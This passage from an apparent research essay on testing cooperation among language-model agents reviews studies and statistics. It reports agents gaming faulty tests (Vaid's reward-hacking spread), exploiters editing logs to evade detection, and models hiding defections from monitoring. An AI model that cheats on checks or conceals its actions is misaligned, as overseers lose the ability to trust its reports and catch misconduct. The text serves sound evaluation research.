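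*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) trained language models to maximise their own rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. The models became greedy in all three, and could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model run with little reasoning. The researchers then used a training method called Advantage Alignment, which encourages an agent to help its partner after things have gone well for the agent and to work against the partner after they have gone badly. A new learner trained against a fixed agent of this kind failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation.

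In a test of autonomy, the exploiter should have the same permissions as the agents at each level. Suppose B plays grim but relies on the log from the earlier example, and A's permission to edit that log lowers the detection rate from 40% to 20%. A's expected gain from one defection then rises from −0.6 to 0.2 points. An exploiter that keeps defecting until B detects it can expect to gain about 0.56 points. If the original agents cooperated in every round at both levels, their cooperation rate wouldn't reveal that A now had an incentive to defect.

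### Why the largest gain found is only a lower bound

If an exploiter reliably gains 5 points, the best possible deviation gains at least 5. But a better exploiter might still profit even if every exploiter tested loses. Even a trained exploiter can find only strategies that its training method can produce, so the result of Piche and colleagues doesn't rule out every way of exploiting their agent.

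Researchers should therefore report which exploiters they tried and how much effort went into each. "Twelve scripts and a model trained for 10,000 games found no gain" is more informative than "defection does not pay". They should also repeat the test when stronger models appear, since these may find breaches that older ones missed. Some runs should replace two agents at once, because replacing one at a time can't reveal a breach that needs both, such as one agent overdrawing the budget while its partner covers it up.

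### How many cooperative partners are enough?

With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.8, as calculated earlier, playing grim beats constant defection if more than 25% of partners also play grim and the rest always defect. Playing grim gains 3 points against a grim partner (10 instead of 7) and loses 1 against a constant defector (4 instead of 5), so it scores higher on average if 3*p* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of grim partners. The deviation test supplies the 3-point gain, which is what the exploiter lost against grim in the table above, but not the 1-point loss from trusting a defector.

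The required share of grim players also depends on the rest of the population. Suppose 20% of partners cooperate unconditionally. Defecting against one of them earns 15 points, compared with 10 for playing grim, so the required share rises from 25% to 45%. Defecting would therefore earn more in a population with 40% grim players, 20% unconditional cooperators and 40% defectors, even though that population might look fairly cooperative. An experimenter who counts cooperative agents should also check how many of them punish defection.

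Grim is convenient for this calculation but usually too harsh for real agents, which make mistakes. Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, study patient players who occasionally make the wrong move. They show that some strategies can take over from a wide range of starting populations, whatever finite set of competitors they face, but no unforgiving strategy can.

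For people, the required share predicts cooperation fairly well. In the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, people in their fifteenth repeated game cooperated in 63% of first rounds when the required share was below one half, and in 20% otherwise. Among set-ups with a share below one half, each 10-percentage-point decrease in the share was associated with an increase in cooperation of about 11 points. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that the same measure helps explain how much people cooperate early in games with a known end.

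The required share is still only a rough guide. The survey's closest set-up to the running example had the same δ and a required share of about 23%, but only 44% of people cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating carried very little risk. In one set-up with a required share of about 5%, for instance, 86% cooperated.

### Letting successful models spread

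The required share matters in a different way if people choose agents by their results. Above 25%, agents that play grim earn more than defectors, so more people will adopt them. Below 25%, defectors earn more and take over. Replicator dynamics is a calculation that follows this process. In one version, each strategy's share of the population is multiplied at every step by

*e*^(0.1 × payoff),

and the results are then scaled so that the shares add up to 100%.

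If 30% of agents play grim and the rest defect, grim earns 5.8 points on average and defection earns 5.6. After one step, the grim share rises to about 30.4%. If it starts at 20%, the payoffs are 5.2 and 5.4, and the share falls to about 19.7%. In later steps, the share keeps rising in the first case and falling in the second. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) derives an upper limit on the range of starting populations that end in defection. This range shrinks towards zero as players become more patient and use more complex strategies, though according to the paper such complexity may be unrealistic.

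Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics in their CoopEval benchmark. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which they counted as two models. All six played four social dilemmas:

- the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the computer-swapping game;
- a public goods game for three players;
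- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money and the other whether to share the returns;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price and the cheaper one gets a bonus, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

The models first played each game once, with nothing to support cooperation. They then played under four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of playing another round together. Under reputation, players got new partners each round and saw those partners' past moves. The other two mechanisms were the mediators and contracts described earlier, with terms that the models proposed and voted on.

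Tewolde and colleagues prove that whenever some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms makes that outcome possible in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round, and the full proof for reputation also requires that players can see their partners' earlier partners too. But players may not reach the better outcome, because everyone defecting remains an equilibrium.

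The table shows average payoffs across the four games, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six models.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
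| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated often. The other models exploited it, so its share shrank and the average payoff fell. The mechanisms reversed this because models that cooperated with each other earned more than those that didn't. As the less successful models disappeared, cooperation became more common.

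Contracts had the highest average with equal shares, but didn't benefit all models equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. An experimenter who looked only at total welfare would miss this difference.

### How far the CoopEval results go

The researchers told every model to maximise its own total points. Cooperation is therefore better evidence that the incentives were sound, because a model following the instruction had no reason to be kind. The models' written reasoning usually mentioned their own payoffs, which is consistent with their following it. But because of the instruction, the results don't show how the same models would behave when working for ordinary users, who may want them to be fair or may never mention other agents.

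The total of more than 50,000 decisions is enough to show broad patterns, but each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so individual results can be very uncertain. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude's payoff was 0.85 ± 0.62 on the game's original scale, where mutual defection gives each player 1. Replicator dynamics can magnify such errors. If one model appears to earn 0.05 points more than another throughout, 1,000 steps will multiply the ratio of its share to the other's by about 150. The large rise in cooperation appeared in all four games, so it is more reliable than any claim about which model wins.

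The fixed set of models is a more serious limitation. Replicator dynamics changes how common each model is but never introduces a new one. The calculation therefore works like a deviation test with six possible exploiters, none of them trained to exploit the others. A seventh model might still gain by exploiting a population that scores 1.00. Tewolde says that tests with stronger and more exploitative agents are under way, and warns that other versions of the same mechanisms could produce a different ranking.

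The models also showed no clear increase in cooperation as games got longer. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, raising δ from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9 lowers the required share from 43% to 25% and then 11%, which should make cooperation more likely. The average payoffs were 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84. The required share may therefore be a poor guide to how language models behave, even if it correctly describes their incentives and helps predict what people do.

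### When imitation makes things worse

Willis and colleagues simulated a similar process and got a much less encouraging result. They imagined 512 users who each choose one of three AI models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and tell it to be either selfish or collective. For each game and attitude, each model wrote 512 strategies in plain language and then translated them into code. Running the code takes far less compute than asking a model for every move, which makes it practical to simulate large groups.

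The strategies played three games of 20 rounds each, in groups of 4 or 64. The first was the public goods game described earlier, in which contributions double. In the second, everyone received a benefit only if at least half the group contributed. In the third, players harvested a resource that could run out. Players were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

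After a few games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. Occasionally a user changed model or attitude at random. Willis and colleagues ran this process for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times. The table shows how many users chose the selfish attitude by the end, and the groups' welfare, from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

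| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Threshold | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

The tendency towards selfishness didn't depend on users copying only the most successful. With the settings used, a user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and a higher-earning one at most 73% of the time. Large groups still had a greater risk of poor outcomes when imitation was made weaker or stronger.

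Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some of them consisted entirely of collective users by chance. If half of all users are collective, about 6% of random groups of four will be entirely collective, but practically no group of 64 will. These groups earn more, so others copy them. This may be part of the explanation, but when the researchers had each user play 16 games per generation instead of four, which should dilute the effect of landing in such a group, the share of collective users hardly changed.

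Incentives also differ between the group sizes. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, an agent that contributes one unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. Raising the multiplier to 32 would keep the return at 0.5 in the larger group, but full cooperation would then earn each agent 32 units instead of 2. Researchers can't change the group size in this game without changing something else that affects cooperation.

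### Why the two studies disagree

The table compares the repetition part of CoopEval, which comes closest to the other study, with the simulation of 512 users.

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players in a group | 2 or 3 | 4 or 64 |
| What players see | Each partner's recent moves | How many others cooperated last round |
| End of the game | Unknown | Known to be round 20 |
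| Instructions | Maximise your own points | Be selfish or be collective |
| What spreads | Successful models | Successful pairs of model and attitude |

Seeing each partner's moves is most useful in two-player games, where a player can punish a defector without harming anyone else. In a group of 64, an agent that defects to punish one free-rider also harms 62 others, and the free-rider may not notice. Knowing which round is last also matters, because the selfish strategies almost always defected in the final round.

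Group size can't be the whole explanation. The repeated three-player public goods game in CoopEval reached 99% of the gain from full cooperation after replicator dynamics, while the groups of four in the other study reached 65%. An experimenter could test which differences matter by changing them one at a time, for example by not telling the groups of four when the game would end, or by showing them who had defected.

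The two studies may therefore describe different real situations. Two agents that repeatedly work on the same codebase are more like the players in CoopEval, while hundreds of anonymous assistants calling one online service are more like the groups of 64. Someone testing a particular arrangement should use the same group size and give the test agents the same information. It would also help to add the best exploiters from the deviation test to the population before running replicator dynamics. If the exploiters spread, the arrangement is vulnerable to anyone who deploys a similar agent, even if the original agents never defect.

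## How many runs are needed, and what can they rule out?

The number of runs usually matters more than the number of agents or decisions when judging whether an arrangement holds, because agents in a group react to one another. Suppose ten agents share a computing budget. One overdraws on Tuesday, the others notice the shortage, and by Thursday all ten are overdrawing. Counting agents would give ten defections and counting decisions might give hundreds, but the arrangement broke down once, perhaps because of a single choice on Tuesday. The unit of analysis should therefore be the group, with each run counting as one observation.

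### Why ten agents are worth fewer than ten observations

The information lost depends on how similarly the agents in a group behave. Suppose each group has *m* agents, and the outcomes of any two agents in the same group have a correlation of ρ (rho). If each outcome has variance σ², the group's average has variance

(σ²/*m*)(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If the *m* agents in a group were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/*m*. A correlation of ρ between them multiplies that variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. This factor is the design effect, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends for experiments that randomise whole classes or hospital departments. For ten agents with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so they give as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. Adding agents to a group barely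 helps, because 100 agents with the same correlation are equivalent to only 1.98 independent ones, and the limit is 2. Doubling the number of groups doubles the information.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) measured this correlation in groups of eight copies of a Qwen model. The copies answered a personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of discussing how to spend a budget. They changed their answers more than copies that had the same instructions but no discussion, and the correlation between changes within a group ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At the top of that range, counting each agent as an independent sample would overstate the sample size by a factor of about 1.9. I expect a higher correlation for defection, because one agent's defection gives the others a reason to defect.

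The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one result, such as whether the group broke down, and compare those results. Three runs per condition are then too few. Even if all three unsupervised groups do worse than all three supervised ones, the *p*-value can't fall below 0.10, because two of the 20 ways to divide six runs into sets of three are that extreme (the observed division and its reverse). Four runs per condition can reach 0.03, but only if every group in one condition does worse than every group in the other. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a software package for small AI evaluations that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

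Runs can also depend on each other. The experiment in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) had 468 runs but only three random seeds, which fixed settings such as the agents' dispositions and order. By the paper's own account, results from the same seed aren't independent replications. A cooperation test should either use a new seed for each run, or use the same set of seeds in every condition and compare runs with the same seed across conditions.

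### Copies fail together

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice even when nothing forces them to. Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a shared game-building project, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their overall rewards. Ten agents defecting together therefore count as close to one observation. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and often run on different models.

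Agents can make similar errors even when they never interact. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on picking the true answer from two options. When the models ran separately, their errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. When copies traded in a prediction market, ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and increasing the number from 5 to 40 did not clearly improve accuracy.

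Repeating one scenario can't show how a model behaves in others. If a model has a weakness that only certain situations trigger, 300 runs of a scenario that doesn't trigger it will all miss it. Spreading the runs over many scenarios gives more information, and the design effect measures how much more. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, ten runs of each of 30 scenarios give as much information as about 55 independent runs, while one run of each of 300 scenarios gives as much as 300.

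Shared weaknesses also matter when one agent supervises another. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both were copies of the same Mistral model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. If an agent and its approver each failed on 10% of tasks, that overlap would mean both failed on about 9.5% of tasks, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from another company made no clear further difference.

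### When cheating spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also become alike by copying each other. Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents in total.

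Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When teammates could see each other's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

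The total of 20,111 makes the evidence look broader than it is, because it counts an agent again in every round and 16,129 of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The network experiment contributes 9,167 to the total but had only 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, but Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect this difference. The choice of problem also mattered a great deal. None of the 3,055 agents working on the second of two problems cheated.

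Vaid's experiments with planted records give stronger evidence about causes. Each agent worked separately and saw the same cheat, and only the accompanying text differed between conditions. Among agents that read that the cheat had been accepted, 96% copied it. Among those that also read one more line, about an audit reversing the acceptance, 68% did. These agents couldn't influence each other, so each can count as a separate observation if the analysis allows for differences between problems, as Vaid's does. Scripted partners offer the same advantage in a cooperation test. They make it easy to study how one agent responds to a defection, but only tests with full groups can show how far the response spreads.

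### What a clean record rules out

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. To interpret a record like this, suppose a failure has probability *p* in each of *n* independent runs. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

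or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Runs, all without a breakdown | 95% upper limit on the breakdown rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

In the replication of the fishing experiment, groups of GPT-4-turbo never emptied the lake. But they had at most five runs, so their true collapse rate could still be 45%. One breakdown in 300 runs would raise the last limit in the table from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

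The limit depends on the number of independent observations. If 300 agents work in 30 groups and no group breaks down, there are 30 observations and the limit is 9.5%, not the 1% that 300 observations would give. For Claude, 84 independent cases would give a limit of 3.5%. But Vaid's conditions with 84 agents usually consisted of 14 problems with six attempts at each. If the problem completely determined whether Claude cheated, there would be only 14 independent observations and the limit would be 19%.

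An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate may not be reassuring, since a company running 1,000 groups of agents could still have ten breakdowns. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a series of clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, should change someone's belief about the failure rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 138 clean trials halve the odds that it is the higher one, and 458 reduce them tenfold. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 clean trials reduce those odds by only 23%.

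For rare failures, Kaur therefore recommends tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. The exploiters from the deviation test could do this. Suppose an exploiter would break a weak arrangement 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt by the exploiter would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary trials at failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. However, it is hard to know whether the exploiter is that good at finding weaknesses.

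More runs under the same conditions can't rule out failures under conditions that the experimenter didn't test. In *History Anchors* (2026), four leading models faced 100 scenarios with a history of harmful actions and never chose an unsafe action, which puts the upper limit on their rate of unsafe choices under those conditions at 3%. When the researchers added one sentence asking for consistency with the earlier behaviour, the same models chose unsafe actions 91–98% of the time.

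Published results of zero can be even harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that some zero or near-zero results from AI developers don't come with a usable count of trials, while others count up to 30 attempts at a challenge as one trial. A cooperation study should state how many groups it ran, how long each run lasted, and whether "0%" means no breakdowns or a small rate rounded down.

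### How many runs a comparison needs

An experimenter comparing two conditions has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. If the breakdown rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

In the earlier hypothetical example, removing supervision raised the stronger model's breakdown rate from 7% to 30%. An 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level requires about 41 runs per condition. By the same standard, detecting the weaker model's rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,200 runs per condition. Detecting the interaction, the 22-percentage-point difference between those two effects, takes about 62 runs in each of the four conditions. An interaction half as large would need roughly four times as many.

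### Why eight models say little about capability

More runs give a better estimate for each model, but they don't increase the number of models being compared. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the model as the unit of comparison and describes counting each response as a separate participant as an error called pseudoreplication.

In the information-sharing game, Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between eight models' general capability and their groups' output, and concluded that capability doesn't predict cooperation. To find the range of correlations compatible with this result, statisticians use Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* into

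*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).

Here *z* is 0.161, and its standard error is 1/√(8 − 3) = 0.447. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.715 to 1.038, which converts back to correlations of about −0.61 to 0.78. More capable models could therefore be much less cooperative, much more cooperative or about the same. With eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant. With 40 models, the interval around the same correlation of 0.16 would be about −0.16 to 0.45.

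Even these intervals assume that the models are independent, but four of the eight came from OpenAI and two from Google. Models from different companies also give identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out. (Newer models also differ in their training, which more models of the same kind wouldn't fix.)

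### Predicting how stronger models will behave

Developers often want to know whether an arrangement will hold with a model that doesn't exist yet. One approach is to fit a curve to existing results and extend it. Suppose three generations of a model, all at the highest autonomy level, have breakdown rates of 2%, 4% and 8%. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 11% for the next generation and 17% two generations after that. If the rate keeps doubling, the predictions are 16% and 64%. With 100 runs per generation, the data couldn't show which curve is right.

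A better test is to hold out the newest model:

1. Using only the older models, fit the breakdown rate against autonomy, capability and their interaction.
2. Write down the predicted rate for the newest model at every autonomy level, with a range.
3. Run the newest model and compare the results with the predictions, and with the simpler guess that it will behave like the model before it.

Passing this test once only weakly supports the fit. If the fit predicts a 10% breakdown rate and the new model gets 50 runs, anything from one to nine breakdowns (2% to 18%) is consistent with the prediction. The fit becomes more credible if it correctly predicts breakdown rates for several successive models, especially at autonomy levels where their rates differ.

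Even accurate past predictions can't rule out a threshold just beyond the tested range, and repeated-game theory gives a reason to expect one. In the computer-swapping game with δ = 0.8, agents do better by cooperating as long as at least 25% of defections are detected through the log. Suppose better models are better at hiding defections, and the detection rate falls from 40% to 34% and then 28% over three generations. Agents that follow their incentives could cooperate throughout, so the breakdown rate would stay flat. If the next generation lowers detection to 22%, agents would do better by defecting, and cooperation may collapse. The danger would have been visible in the falling detection rate but not in the breakdown rate. It therefore makes sense to measure detection rates and deviation gains at every level, and to extrapolate them along with the breakdown rate.

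Sudden changes do occur in practice. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) describes agents on long tasks that went sharply from reliable success to collapse as they had to keep track of more. The boundary differed between models, and the researchers needed closely spaced tests to locate it. Willis and colleagues found that Gemini's strategies for harvesting a shared resource held up in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), developers can predict a model's overall error before training it, but they can't predict individual capabilities this way when those capabilities change abruptly. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, warns that unsafe propensities "tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale".

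### Deciding what to count before the results arrive

An experimenter with many measures and conditions will probably find a striking result somewhere by chance. The design proposed earlier, which changes six settings one at a time from both extremes, requires twelve comparisons per model. If no setting had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one *p*-value fell below 0.05.

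Holm's method corrects for running twelve tests by comparing the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Suppose the three smallest are 0.003, 0.010 and 0.040. The first passes because it is below 0.0042. The second fails because it is above 0.0045, and so all the larger ones fail too. Without the correction, all three would have counted as findings because they are below 0.05.

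Corrections for multiple comparisons only work if researchers report every comparison, which is one reason to preregister. Before each experiment, Vaid stored a protocol that fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a predicted range for each hypothesis. Vaid dated later amendments and gave a reason for each. These files were kept in the project's own repository. A public registry would let outsiders check the dates independently. Preregistration also makes failed predictions visible. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that switching to another company's model would reduce shared failures further, and they reported that it didn't.

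The protocol for a cooperation test should define what counts as a breakdown, the unit of analysis and the rule for excluding crashed runs. It should also specify when the experiment stops, because checking after every run and stopping at the first significant result produces many false alarms. Researchers who want to stop early can use a sequential test, which allows repeated checks. *Physical AI* (2026) describes one that compares robot control systems with up to 32% fewer trials and no loss of accuracy.

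Exploration is still useful, as long as the final test uses fresh data. If an experimenter tries 50 scenarios and keeps the five with the most breakdowns, those five need new runs with new seeds, just as the most successful exploiter does in a deviation test. When Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models in *Propensity Inference*, they took explicit precautions against circular analysis, where the same data both suggest a result and seem to confirm it.

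## Has cooperation held as models have become more capable?

Published tests show no single trend. Two studies from 2025 found that language models cooperated less when they reasoned before acting. Several tests from 2026 found that newer models cooperated at least as much as older ones. The designs differ too much to settle the question by counting the main findings on each side.

### The 2025 finding that reasoning reduces cooperation

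*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) begins with a one-round public goods game in which contributions are doubled and split equally among all four players. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first decision reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

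They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 one-round games.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
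| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same, with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Only the Claude row compares a model with itself, and cooperation barely fell there. In the other rows, the two models also had different training, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The 15-step test kept the model the same, but GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps. In the one example Li and Shirado give, the last step included "ensure self-interest", so the list may have changed GPT-4o's goal as well as how much it reasoned.

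A one-round game also can't show whether an arrangement would last, because defecting always earns more and nobody can retaliate. Li and Shirado's ten-round version is more relevant. All-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%, and the group's cooperation rate ended below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

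A lone free-rider gets 2.5 units in this game, so the formula for repeated games gives a threshold of (2.5 − 2)/(2.5 − 1) = 1/3. Cooperation could therefore be an equilibrium if agents expected at least a one-in-three chance of another round, and the o1 groups may have missed a chance to earn more by cooperating. But the prompt described future interactions only as uncertain, so o1 may have treated every round as the last.

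o1 was also less willing to enforce cooperation. It paid to punish a player who had mistreated someone else in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents enforce cooperation in a 15-round game. Each round, seven agents received 20 tokens each to keep or contribute, and contributions grew by 60% before being split equally among the group. Agents could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and three other non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed less, averaging 5.4 and 9.2 tokens.

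The results for o3-mini complicate this story, because the researchers ran it at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 |

With more reasoning, o3-mini contributed more but earned less. Each agent gets 40 tokens a round if nobody contributes and 52 if everyone contributes everything. The contributions at high reasoning effort should have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens, but punishment, which takes three tokens from its target for each token spent, apparently destroyed more than ten tokens per agent per round. The agents would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished, although the contributions alone would suggest that reasoning had helped the group.

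### What later tests changed

Later work suggests that reasoning makes models more responsive to their situation, which can raise or lower cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Their cooperation depended mainly on how the partner played, which affected them more than it affected models without reasoning. They also cooperated about 62% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42% with those who had a bad one.

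The same study included a harmony game, in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The reasoning models cooperated every time, while the models without reasoning did not. The study ran each model only once in each condition, but the result helps explain the earlier findings. A model that identifies which choice earns it the higher score will cooperate in a harmony game and, if it is maximising only its own score, defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. A model that cooperates in both games may not have distinguished between their incentives.

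*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also links reasoning to responsiveness, although it tested only one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. As Qwen3 models increased in size, they came steadily closer to the way people play a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus, so the result suggests that larger models were better at thinking about an opponent's next move. Nothing else in the study improved so regularly with size. Cooperation could also change sharply between generations of similar size. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them.

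Such jumps suggest that training affects cooperation. In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, which company made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. The models differed much less in how well they coordinated and competed. Companies differ in many ways, including their data and safety training, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause.

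Altered copies of a model give a closer comparison. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) placed 625 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. The study tested nine open-weight models, including versions modified to refuse fewer requests. The modified versions cooperated at different rates from the originals. Removing refusals probably leaves most of a model's skills intact, so the difference is more likely due to a change in disposition than a change in skill.

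### The same test on successive models

Most comparisons of old and new models also change the test. One exception is an experiment from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), which another researcher repeated with newer models.

Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each style of prompt, they requested 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and turned them into code. Twelve players, each assigned one of the three attitudes, then played 1,000 rounds against every other player, drawing a new strategy with their assigned attitude for each match. The simulation then copied one player, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaced a random player. This continued until all twelve had the same attitude.

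Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the procedure to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote strategies under three prompts: a direct request, a story that hid the game, and an instruction to criticise and rewrite its first attempt. When the population started with four players of each attitude, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

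That count is less decisive than it sounds, because in four of the ten combinations the cooperative attitude beat the neutral one by two percentage points or less. But the difference between these two attitudes hardly matters, since neutral strategies nearly always cooperated with cooperative ones. A more informative measure is how often the aggressive attitude took over, which was in 2–27% of runs, always below the 33% expected if attitude made no difference.

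The next table shows the aggressive attitude's share of wins, averaged over the three prompts. "Mistakes" means each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

| Starting population | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of each attitude | 11% | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| Four of each, with mistakes | 23% | 27% | 22% | 23% |
| Eight of twelve aggressive | 42% | 34% | 50% | 32% |
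| Eight of twelve aggressive, with mistakes | 54% | 62% | 61% | 59% |

In runs without mistakes, aggressive strategies took over no more often with the newer models than with the older ones, and less often when those strategies started in the majority. In runs with mistakes, the newer models had no clear advantage. The older study probably used 100 runs per condition, compared with 500 in the newer one, so differences of a few points mean little.

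The self-criticism prompt is the closest this experiment comes to making a model more capable without changing the model itself. It made aggressive strategies more competitive in all four newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive strategies earned 61% as much as cooperative ones under the direct prompt and 91% as much under the self-criticism prompt. Aggressive takeovers rose from 2% to 23% when the population started balanced, and from 12% to 59% when eight of the twelve players started aggressive. The effect was much weaker for GPT-5.4 Mini, where takeovers in a balanced population rose only from 2% to 4%.

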